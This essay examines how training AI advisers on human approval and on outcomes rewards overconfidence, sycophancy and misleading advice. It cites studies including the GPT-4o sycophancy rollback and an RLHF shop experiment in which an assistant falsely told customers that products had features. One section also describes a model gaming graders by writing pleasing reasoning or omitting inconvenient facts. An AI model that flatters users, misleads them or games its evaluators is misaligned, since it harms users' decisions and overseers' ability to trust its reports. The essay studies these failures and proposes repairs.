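In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chance that each of several shares would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. His confidence made students think he knew more, and in the third experiment it also affected how many of his judgments they thought had been right. Price and Stone use the term "confidence heuristic"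 for the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

Treating an adviser's confidence as a sign of accuracy is reasonable when she is penalized for confident mistakes. Suppose she gains 1 point when she sounds certain and a client follows her advice, loses 3 points if the client then finds out she was wrong, and gets nothing for hedging. If her chance of being right is p and clients discover every mistake, sounding certain earns her an average of 1 − 3(1 − p) points. This is positive only if p is above two-thirds, so clients can learn something about her accuracy from her confidence. If clients discover only one mistake in five, the average is 1 − 0.6(1 − p), which is positive even when p is zero. Every adviser then does best by sounding certain, whatever her accuracy, so clients can no longer use confidence to judge who is likely to be right.

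When a model is trained on human approval, a rater judges its advice within minutes, so a confident error lowers the model's reward only if the rater notices it. An error in a forecast about a treaty's next five years doesn't lower the reward, because the rater can't yet check it.

Human advisers, too, often avoid the consequences of overconfidence. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that long practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback reduces overconfidence, but that life rarely provides such feedback. Police officers, for example, become more confident that they can detect lies as they gain experience, though experience does not always bring expertise.

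### Early evidence from language models

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to answer either assertively or cautiously, then asked crowd workers to mark the errors without telling them about the instructions. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowd workers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers. Ratings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness, though good answers may also tend to sound more assertive.

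*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that raters dislike doubt more than they like certainty. In the preference data it examined, expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02 percent of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47 percent of those they chose. Phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected answers. A reward model trained on such data gave an average score of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to those expressing certainty and −1.86 to those expressing doubt.

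By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 5.89 points means the reward model predicts that people will prefer the plain statement 99.7 percent of the time. But the raters chose doubtful text only 9 percent less often than plain text. Part of the difference arises because the test scored openings such as "I think it's" with no answer attached, so nothing else could affect the score.

A model trained this way would learn to state its answers plainly, and readers take a plain answer as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues had people play a trivia game in which they could rely on an AI system's answer or look up the answer themselves. Participants relied on plain answers nearly 90 percent of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

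In another version, players learned how their decision had turned out after each question. They made the right choice 97 percent of the time when the system's confidence matched its accuracy. When the system gave five confident wrong answers early on, they made the right choice 76 percent of the time in the early rounds and only 86 percent later, after the system had become reliable. Players who had seen five needlessly doubtful answers recovered to 98 percent. Each version had only 25 players, but the results suggest that people use confidence well when it matches accuracy, and that early overconfidence does lasting harm to their decisions. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the overreliance finding beyond English.

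In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a random confidence rating between 7 and 10 and the other with a random rating between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the higher confidence rating, even when people had rejected the answer. Models trained with RLHF also gave mostly high confidence ratings to their own answers, while the same models before RLHF gave a wider range of ratings.

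### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback. The second explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed the model's memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting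 sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before the launch, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The user trial measured thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage. These reflect the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded, so OpenAI was unlikely to learn from the trial that answers had become more pleasing but worse. None of its pre-launch tests specifically measured sycophancy.

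A few expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but users liked the update and OpenAI released it. The company later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future launches if testers raise such concerns, even when user trials look good.

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI's accounts don't establish that this data is too risky to use, because several things changed at once. They also suggest that a stronger training signal can limit the effect of people's preference for agreement, as long as developers don't dilute that signal.

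### Satisfied customers and worse purchases

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured what training for satisfaction does to honesty in a simulated shop. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of "bullshit", which is speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. In each of 3,600 scenarios, a customer wanted a product with a certain feature. The AI assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left the matter open. These are the shares of cases in which an assistant based on Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, told the customer that the product had the feature:

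| What the assistant's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three situations are equally common, the original assistant had evidence for the feature 73 percent of the time when it answered "yes". After training, it had evidence only 39 percent of the time, not much better than the 33 percent for an assistant that always answered yes. The assistant misled customers most often when it had no information, which is the situation closest to the treaty.

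Liang and colleagues then asked whether training had confused the model about the facts or made its statements depend less on them. They estimated its belief in each statement from the probability it gave to "true" on a multiple-choice question, and defined a Bullshit Index:

Index = 1 − |correlation between the model's belief and its claim|

Suppose a model gives half of all statements a 90 percent chance of being true and the other half 10 percent. If it asserts only the likely ones, the correlation between its beliefs and its claims is 1 and the index is 0. If it asserts all the likely ones and four-fifths of the unlikely ones, the correlation falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. RLHF raised the index by 0.285, mainly because the model's claims depended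 less on its beliefs, not because its beliefs became less accurate.

Satisfaction also rose, with more than 80 percent of the trained assistant's answers earning the top rating, a 48 percent increase. But the assistant more often used true statements to mislead, such as by praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks, and these statements harmed customers' choices nearly twice as much as before.

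The experiment used small models and trained them for immediate satisfaction, without the other reward signals that companies use. On a broader set of 2,400 advice scenarios, various kinds of misleading language increased by only about 8 to 10 percent. The shop results are therefore better evidence of the effects of training only on approval than of how companies' chatbots behave.

### When people like advice that does not help them

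A single rating can't show whether advice was both welcome and useful, so some researchers measure the two separately. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared the answers of 11 AI models with people's answers to the same requests for advice. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned 49 percent more often than people did. They also sided with the user in 51 percent of 2,000 disputes taken from a Reddit forum, where the community had judged the user to be wrong in every case.

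Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being the person most Reddit users had blamed in a dispute, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, people talked to an AI model for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives. The table gives the effect of an endorsing adviser compared with a critical one, on seven-point scales.

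| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People gave better ratings to the advice that left them surer of themselves and less willing to make amends. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply. These participants rated it higher than those who thought it came from an AI system, but the reply influenced their judgment no more strongly. Whether the tone was warm or neutral made no difference to participants' judgment either. Participants often described the models that sided with them as "objective" or "fair".

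The Reddit community's verdicts gave a rough standard for judging the imagined disputes, but nobody knew who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some people may have been right to feel surer of themselves. The experiments also had no neutral adviser, so some of the gap in ratings may come from dislike of criticism rather than enjoyment of praise. A model trained on such ratings would learn to avoid criticism in either case.

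Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tracked the effects of advice over a longer period in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025). They randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to nine groups, and each participant talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth discussed hobbies. About 95 percent of participants answered further questions two to three weeks later.

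By the follow-up, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 percent in the hobby group. People followed high-stakes advice about as readily as trivial advice. But advice on problems brought no lasting gain in well-being. Compared with the hobby group, combined well-being scores were 0.09 points lower immediately after the conversation and 0.02 points lower at the follow-up (95 percent interval for the follow-up difference, −0.07 to 0.04).

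This result shows that a developer can't treat people's willingness to act on advice as evidence that the advice helps them. It doesn't show that the advice was bad, since good career advice may take longer than three weeks to improve someone's life, and well-being is only one of its possible benefits. The trial also involved a single conversation with an older model, relied on people's own reports of what they did, and blocked the few harmful replies.

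Approval in ordinary use is a similarly poor guide. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a user might come away with false beliefs, adopt values that were not their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk was of false beliefs, and it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had written, and one wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition".

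People who click a rating button may not be typical users, and Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm. They also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

All these measurements used models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may differ for current models, though people's preferences have probably changed less.

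### What approval can still teach a model

Preference data also carry real information. Hosking and colleagues had one group of people rate 900 answers for overall quality and another group mark ten types of error in them. Six types lowered the overall rating, and the other four were too rare to judge. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. OpenAI likewise says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

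In Leng and colleagues' experiments, ordinary RLHF generally made models more accurate but worse calibrated. Raters may also have good reason to dislike doubtful answers. When Zhou and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions, answers that expressed certainty were right 53 percent of the time and those that expressed doubt only 32 percent, so a rater who marked down every doubtful answer would have marked down mostly wrong ones. The problem arises if a model trained on those ratings learns to drop the doubt without correcting the answer, which is the causal failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe.

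Approval is thus most useful for catching faults that a reader can see, such as a memo that ignores the minister's question, and less useful for catching mistakes that take effort to check, as the earlier experiments on misled graders also showed.

### Repairs

A developer can check a reward model for unwanted biases before training on it. In one test, described in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a language model rewrites an answer to touch on many topics without detail, then writes another version of about the same length that covers one point in depth. If the reward model scores the vague version higher, training a chatbot on its scores will probably make the chatbot vaguer.

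Leng and colleagues tried to correct the taste for confidence. Their first method retrains the reward model so that high confidence raises the score of answers people preferred and lowers the score of answers they rejected. On a set of school mathematics problems, this reduced the calibration error of an 8-billion-parameter model by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. Their second method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training:

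Adjusted reward = R + 2 × (R − A) × (s − 0.5)

Here R is the reward for the answer without its confidence rating, A is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. At 90 percent confidence, an answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8, and one that scores a point below average loses 0.8. This adjustment also improved calibration in their tests, but it is not a proper scoring rule. It is linear in s, so whenever the expected score is above average, stating 100 percent confidence gives the highest expected reward.

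Both methods also use people's preferences as the standard of correctness. If raters like a mistaken treaty memo, the model will learn to be confident about it. The methods therefore work best where raters can usually tell correct answers from incorrect ones. For forecasts that have already resolved, a developer can avoid the problem by scoring them against the outcomes with a proper scoring rule.

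Another option is to use better raters. To protect the participants in their trial, Luettgau and colleagues paid licensed clinicians, occupational coaches and family counsellors to grade examples of advice, then trained a small model on the grades. It distinguished safe advice from harmful advice with 96 percent accuracy, compared with 77 percent before this training and 93 percent for GPT-4o. Expert judgment can therefore improve a small model's grading, but these professions have established standards for what counts as harmful, while arms-control experts have no comparable standards for judging a five-year forecast.

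OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice people soon regret, but later ratings may partly measure who tends to follow advice. In the British trial, participants who had followed the advice rated its effect on how they felt roughly one point higher on a five-point scale, two to three weeks later, than those who had not. The gap was the same whether they had discussed a personal problem or a hobby.

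Shapira and colleagues propose penalising agreement in the reward by just enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. In the minister's example, a penalty of 0.5 would cancel the advantage of agreeing answers and return the model to its original rate of agreement. But they define sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief, and nobody yet knows whether the minister's belief is false. A developer could set the penalty using questions with known answers and apply it to the treaty as well, but if raters are less biased towards agreement on the treaty, the penalty would be too large and the model would learn to contradict ministers who are right.

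## Judging strategic decisions by their results

A developer who distrusts raters' first impressions could instead reward an AI adviser according to how its advice turned out. For example, if a minister follows the AI's advice to insist on inspections and the treaty survives the year, the AI earns a reward regardless of how its memo sounded. But luck affects the result, and people who know how a decision turned out find it hard to judge the decision fairly.

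### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is judging a decision by its result rather than by what the decision-maker could have known at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, had 20 students rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart bypass for a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8 percent of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when told the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when told the man had died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70.

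The students might have suspected that the physician knew something the description left out, so a later experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. Forty students rated the thinking of a man who chose between $200 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $300, on a scale from −30 to 30.

| His choice | What happened | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble | He won $300 | 7.5 |
| The gamble | He won nothing | −6.5 |
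| The certain $200 | The gamble would have lost | 15.1 |
| The certain $200 | The gamble would have won | 9.3 |

After the first experiment, the researchers asked eight students whether results should count, and seven said no. Those seven had rated successes higher anyway, as had all four students who believed they had ignored the results.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. The gap in ratings between the success and failure versions was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original study, where students saw both versions and often remembered their earlier answers. Among people who said that results should not count, the gap was still 0.64 standard deviations.

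Results can still be evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey accept that someone who knows only that a decision ended in disaster should suspect it was a bad one, because the decision-maker may have had information the judge doesn't. A result is stronger evidence about an adviser when good advice makes a bigger difference to the odds of success. Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be good or bad. If good advisers succeed 90 percent of the time and bad ones 30 percent, one success raises the chance that this adviser is good from 50 to 75 percent. If the rates are 55 and 50 percent, one success raises it only to 52.4 percent.

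### From biased ratings to biased advice

The closest evidence for language models concerns hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that it had been likely all along. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites two earlier studies. Malberg and colleagues (2025) included hindsight among 30 biases they tested in 20 models, and Matsuura and colleagues (2026) found shifts consistent with it when models compared clinical timelines. These tests are only indirect evidence about outcome bias, because a model could estimate the odds correctly and still mark down a decision that ended badly. A developer could test for outcome bias directly, with little effort, by giving an AI grader the same treaty memo twice, once with a note that the treaty survived and once with a note that it collapsed, and comparing the marks.

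Graders that never see results can also favor systems that make bad decisions. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), an AI judge gave its highest rank to the system whose decisions had the worst outcomes. That system wrote fluently but recommended too many interventions. The test used one family of judges on one task, and the researchers defined the outcomes themselves instead of observing them.

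If ratings that reflect results become rewards, some of the luck in them averages out over many decisions, but the rewards still favor advice that usually turns out well, which isn't always the best advice. Suppose the minister's country loses 1 unit a year by running inspections, which prevent cheating. Without inspections it loses nothing in 98 years out of 100, but in the other two the rival cheats and does 100 units of damage. The country therefore loses an average of 2 units a year by skipping inspections, twice as much as by running them, yet skipping them has the better result 98 percent of the time.

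A grading scale from −3 to 3 is too narrow to penalise the disaster a hundred times more heavily than the cost of inspections. If the grader gives 3 to a quiet year without inspections, 2 to a quiet year with them and −3 to a disaster, skipping inspections averages 2.88, so training will favour it. Using the actual costs as the reward instead would rank the policies correctly on average, but a fifty-year record of skipping inspections has a 36 percent chance of containing no disaster.

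### Too few crises to compare

Even when disasters are common enough to see, telling a good policy from a slightly worse one takes a great many decisions. If two policies succeed at rates p and q, the number of decisions needed for each is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Against a policy that succeeds half the time, the formula gives these numbers:

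| Success rate of the better policy | Decisions needed for each policy |
|---|---|
| 55% | 1,560 |
| 60% | 384 |
| 70% | 90 |
| 90% | 17 |

A state that faced one comparable crisis a year would need more than 3,000 years to detect a five-point advantage. It could detect only a very large difference within a few decades, and by then the weapons and governments involved would have changed.

A developer can learn something with less certainty than that. After 20 tries of each policy, the one that succeeds 55 percent of the time will be ahead in about 56 percent of cases and behind in about 32 percent, so choosing the policy with the better record is still better than tossing a coin. Training can also pool thousands of different decisions, as it does with forecasts. Pooling works if the decisions share something a model can learn, such as how often opponents carry out threats. It is less clear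 what very different decisions share, such as cutting prices at a car wash and signing an arms treaty.

### Why gamblers have the best records

Keeping whichever of several versions of a model gets the best results can favour risk-taking in strategic advisers, as it can in forecasters. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March in which many firms compete for first place. As the number of firms grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be the firm whose results vary most, whatever its average.

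Suppose a developer tests 1,000 AI advisers on one large decision each and keeps the ten with the best results. Each adviser's results are normally distributed. Nine hundred advisers are cautious, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The other hundred are gamblers, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. About nine of the ten winners will be gamblers. On their next decision, the winners will average about 0.1, while ten advisers picked at random would average 0.9.

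Selecting advisers by their results has made things worse here, but a longer record would fix this. If each adviser made 100 independent decisions, the best gambler would average about 0.75, which is below the average of nearly every cautious adviser.

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found a similar pattern in economists' quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation for the Wall Street Journal. The analyst who correctly predicted six unusual events, more than anyone else, had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5 percent on average, compared with 17.4 percent for the others, as Denrell (2013) explains in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*. Another forecaster came closest in the final period by predicting high inflation when most expected it to be low. He credited a visit to a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In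 the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

One analyst's record proves little, though Denrell says laboratory studies confirmed the pattern. A pundit who predicts every year that every treaty will collapse will have predicted every collapse that occurs. A developer who scores all of the pundit's forecasts will notice the false alarms, but one who looks for advisers who predicted a particular collapse will pick the pundit.

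Early luck can also bring further success, as when a song attracts listeners because it is already popular. Liu and Tsay describe a 2012 model of this process by Denrell and Chengwei Liu, in which the top performers have less ability on average than those just below them. Data on 8,297 acts in the American music charts fit this prediction. Acts that reached the top 20 averaged no better than 40th to 45th place with their next single, while acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best prospects. An AI adviser with a lucky start could likewise attract clients in stronger positions, whose successes would then improve its record.

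Repeatedly selecting firms by their performance doesn't always increase the share of skilled ones. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens simulated 50 firms in *When More Selection is Worse* (2017), each with a skill of either 1 or 0. A firm's performance was its skill plus luck, and in every period new firms replaced the worst-performing tenth. When each firm drew its luck once and kept it, and very large strokes of luck were fairly common, the share of skilled firms first rose and then fell back towards one half.

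As with heavy-tailed grading errors, an enormous score mostly reflects luck. Luck in this simulation followed Student's t distribution with one degree of freedom, so a firm that scores 2 has a 71 percent chance of being skilled, but the chance falls to 55 percent at a score of 10 and 50.5 percent at a score of 100. After many rounds, only firms with enormous scores are left. When firms instead drew new luck in every period, the share of skilled firms kept rising. Developers should therefore retest the surviving versions of a model on new decisions, so that one lucky result doesn't carry a version through every round.

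### What more data cannot fix

Averaging results over enough decisions removes luck but not bias, just as averaging graders' scores leaves the biases they share. One source of bias is that a developer can't see the counterfactual, the result the other choice would have produced. Suppose 90 of 100 treaties would survive without inspections and 95 would survive with them. A developer who rewards every survival credits inspections with 95 successes, although they saved only five treaties. Comparing inspected treaties with uninspected ones can also mislead, because ministers mostly inspect rivals they already distrust. Assigning inspections at random would solve this, but no government is likely to agree to it.

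Knowing how the alternative would have turned out wouldn't settle whether a single decision was good, either. In the roulette experiment, the students knew what the rejected gamble would have paid, and they reacted to that luck as well.

Harms that appear after the reward is computed cause a different bias. A threat might win a concession worth 1 point this year but lead the rival to rearm, resulting in a loss of 3 points over the following decade. If the developer computes the reward after twelve months, the threat looks like a success. Training on a million such cases would only strengthen the model's tendency to recommend threats.

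Prevented disasters are even harder to count. If the minister reinforces a border after a warning and no attack follows, the record looks the same whether she deterred an attack or the rival never planned one. A model rewarded only when the events it warns of happen would learn to stop giving warnings that prevent those events. The written record is also skewed toward failures because, as Baron and Hershey remark, people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well.

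### Advice tested on real businesses

Small businesses make decisions far more often than states do, and researchers can randomly choose which owners get advice. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes such a trial with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya. About half could ask for advice over WhatsApp from an assistant built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The others received a standard business guide, which almost nobody mentioned using. The researchers surveyed both groups four times over two months and combined their revenues and profits into one index.

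The average effect was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.06 to 0.16, so the trial could not show whether the assistant helped overall. According to the later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, businesses that had been doing poorly did nearly 10 percent worse because of the assistant, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. The evidence for the loss is stronger, with a p-value of 0.007 in the working paper, compared with 0.07 for the gain.

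Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. A program that Otis and colleagues trained to predict an owner's group from her questions was right 49.2 percent of the time, no better than chance. The groups differed in which of the assistant's roughly two dozen suggestions they carried out. Among the weaker businesses, 39 percent of owners without the assistant mentioned price cuts or advertising, and the assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Owners of stronger businesses picked advice that fitted their situation, such as finding other sources of power during blackouts. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it would explain how similar advice could help some businesses and hurt others.

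The study also shows why training on results is difficult. If profits were the reward, a model would be rewarded for advice sent to a capable owner and penalised for nearly identical advice sent to a struggling one. It might learn something useful, such as giving fewer generic suggestions to people who can't tell which ones suit them, or it might learn only to recognise which owners were going to do well. Two months is also a short period for measuring profits, because a price cut can lower them at first and bring in customers later. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the size of the effects may have changed, but the results of advice will still depend on who receives it.

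Other studies compare AI systems' strategic judgments with those of experts, which is quicker than waiting for results. Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, had language models rank 60 business models written by AI and another 60 that people had entered in a competition. Single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but combining many of them produced rankings that tended to resemble those of human experts. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* used data from a start-up accelerator and a start-up competition, and found that language models could write and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors.

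These results show that a model can reproduce expert opinion on a business plan, but not that the plans it ranks highly make more money. The Kenyan trial is a reason not to assume they do, since sensible-looking advice left some owners worse off. Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026) write that asking whether AI can do strategy forces people to say what strategy is. Scoring a model by its agreement with experts relies on the experts' answer to that question.

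### Hiding the result from the grader

A grader who doesn't know how a decision turned out can't show outcome bias. A developer could therefore limit the evidence to what was available at the time of the decision and ask only whether the advice used it well. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) takes this approach to AI systems that treat simulated patients, because a recommendation that is right today may be wrong after tomorrow's test. Each piece of evidence has a random four-character code. A system that cites the code of a test result the researchers haven't yet given it must have had access to later evidence.

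Limiting a test case to what was known at the time is difficult. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) examines test cases built from hospital discharge summaries, which doctors write after they know the diagnosis. Language models found the diagnosis much more easily from these summaries than from a reconstruction of what staff knew when the patient arrived. The paper treats this gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. Histories of diplomatic crises probably have the same flaw, since historians tend to quote the cables that turned out to matter.

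A model can exploit this kind of grading by writing reasoning that the grader likes, as happens with rubrics, or by leaving inconvenient facts out of the record. Baron and Hershey note that results are most useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. If an adviser hid a report that the rival was cheating, a grader who saw only the adviser's record might approve of its memo, and the treaty's collapse might be the first sign of a problem.

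### Running the decision many times

Simulation solves the shortage of crises. A developer can simulate a thousand futures for each option in a decision and reward the option with the better average result. The average measures the quality of the choice rather than the luck of a single outcome, and the comparison shows what would have happened under the other option. The Forecasting Research Institute's work with the strategy game Freeciv relies on the same advantage.

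An average over simulated runs is only as accurate as the simulator. Suppose a threat gains 10 points if the rival backs down and loses 10 if it doesn't, while quiet diplomacy always gains 1. If the simulated rival backs down 70 percent of the time, threats average +4, with a standard error of only about 0.09 after 10,000 runs. If real rivals back down 40 percent of the time, threats average −2. Extra runs reduce the standard error but don't correct the simulator, so the developer becomes very confident that threats are the better choice when diplomacy is.

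Training makes this worse, because it favours actions whose success the simulator overestimates. In a design like Forethought's, where a "game master" program decides in text what each move achieves, a bold plan might succeed because it reads well, and the reward would again depend on a grader's approval. A game with fixed rules avoids that problem, but its rules are much simpler than diplomacy. Developers could also use several simulators with different assumptions and keep only advice that does well in all of them. As with panels of graders, this helps only to the extent that the simulators make different errors.

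### Comparing advice with a baseline

Real results are less noisy when they are measured against a good baseline. Suppose half of all crises are easy, with a 90 percent chance of ending well, and half are hard, with a 10 percent chance. A developer who ignores the difference needs about 1,560 decisions for each policy to detect a five-percentage-point improvement. If the developer knows in advance how hard each crisis is and adjusts for it, about 560 are enough. The Kenyan researchers did something similar by surveying every business three times before the trial and adjusting for its earlier performance.

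When people bet on a decision's outcome, market prices can supply both the baseline and a quick grade. If the treaty's odds of survival rise from 60 to 70 percent when the minister announces inspections, the adviser could earn credit that afternoon. But a model rewarded this way may learn to recommend whatever impresses traders, and when few people are trading, a small bet can move the price. An adviser that can choose its own cases could also look for crises in which the market underestimates the chance of a good outcome, then take credit when they end well.

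Experts can estimate the odds for decisions that have no market, but rewarding a model for agreeing with their choices would limit how good it could become. If experts pick the better of two options 70 percent of the time, a perfect adviser will agree with them only 70 percent of the time and score lower than a model that always copies them. Developers can instead ask experts only to estimate, before anyone acts, how likely a crisis is to end well. They can then grade the model's advice by how far results beat those odds over many cases.

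## Agreement and satisfaction as measures of AI mediation

Researchers often judge AI mediators by how often people agree or how satisfied they feel afterwards, because the parties can say at once whether they accept the result. But people can agree to a bad settlement. In a good settlement, both sides understand what they are accepting, the terms are fair, each side does better than it would without a deal, and the agreement lasts.

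Suppose X and Y have two issues to settle. Issue A is worth 80 points to X and 20 to Y, while issue B is worth 20 to X and 80 to Y.

| Settlement | Points for X | Points for Y | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
| They split both issues equally | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| X gets A and Y gets B | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| X gets A and half of B | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| X gets B and Y gets A | 20 | 20 | 40 |

All four settlements count as agreements. The parties may also be as satisfied with the equal split as with the trade in the second row, because an equal split looks fair and neither side knows it could have had 80 points. Training a mediator on agreement or satisfaction would then not reward it for finding the trade. Joint points distinguish the two settlements, but they don't measure fairness. The settlement worth 130 joint points scores higher than the equal split, even though Y gets less from it.

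The joint point total also depends on both sides answering honestly. Suppose a mediator gives each issue to the side that values it more, then shifts shares until both sides have equal points. If X falsely claims that A is worth 40 to it and B is worth 60, it gets all of A and about 29 percent of B. The mediator records 57 points for each side. By X's true values, X has about 86 points and Y has 57, for a joint total of 143 instead of the 160 that honest answers would have produced.

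### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it helps groups of about five people write a joint statement on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question:

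1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. A smaller reward model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. A statement that would beat every other one in head-to-head votes always wins, and near-identical drafts can't split the vote.
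5. The system repeats this selection to produce several statements. The participants rank them, then write private critiques of the top one.
6. The system drafts and selects new statements using the critiques, and the participants vote again.

The reward model learned from earlier participants' rankings, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The drafting model learned to imitate statements that earlier participants had rated highly. Both models are therefore optimised for endorsement, meaning people's acceptance or approval of a text. The optimisation is fairly light because the system only picks the best of 16 drafts. Training the drafting model against the reward model with reinforcement learning would optimise for endorsement much more strongly.

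### Preferred statements and converging views

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received instructions and could earn a bonus for writing the statement that the group preferred, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement over the mediator's in 56 percent of cases. The machine's statements were about 20 percent longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Another 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

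Participants also preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. In another experiment, groups ranked new statements higher when the system had received their critiques than when it hadn't, so the preference was not just due to the revised statement coming later.

Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the difference between the percentages of its members on each side of a question, so a four-to-one split scores 60 percentage points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average across the three main experiments. When one person in a group of five joins the majority, the score rises by 40 points, so the average gain equals one such change in every five groups. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

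Group agreement didn't rise when people only read each other's opinions. Views converged similarly in rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the procedure may matter more than whether a person or the machine writes the statement.

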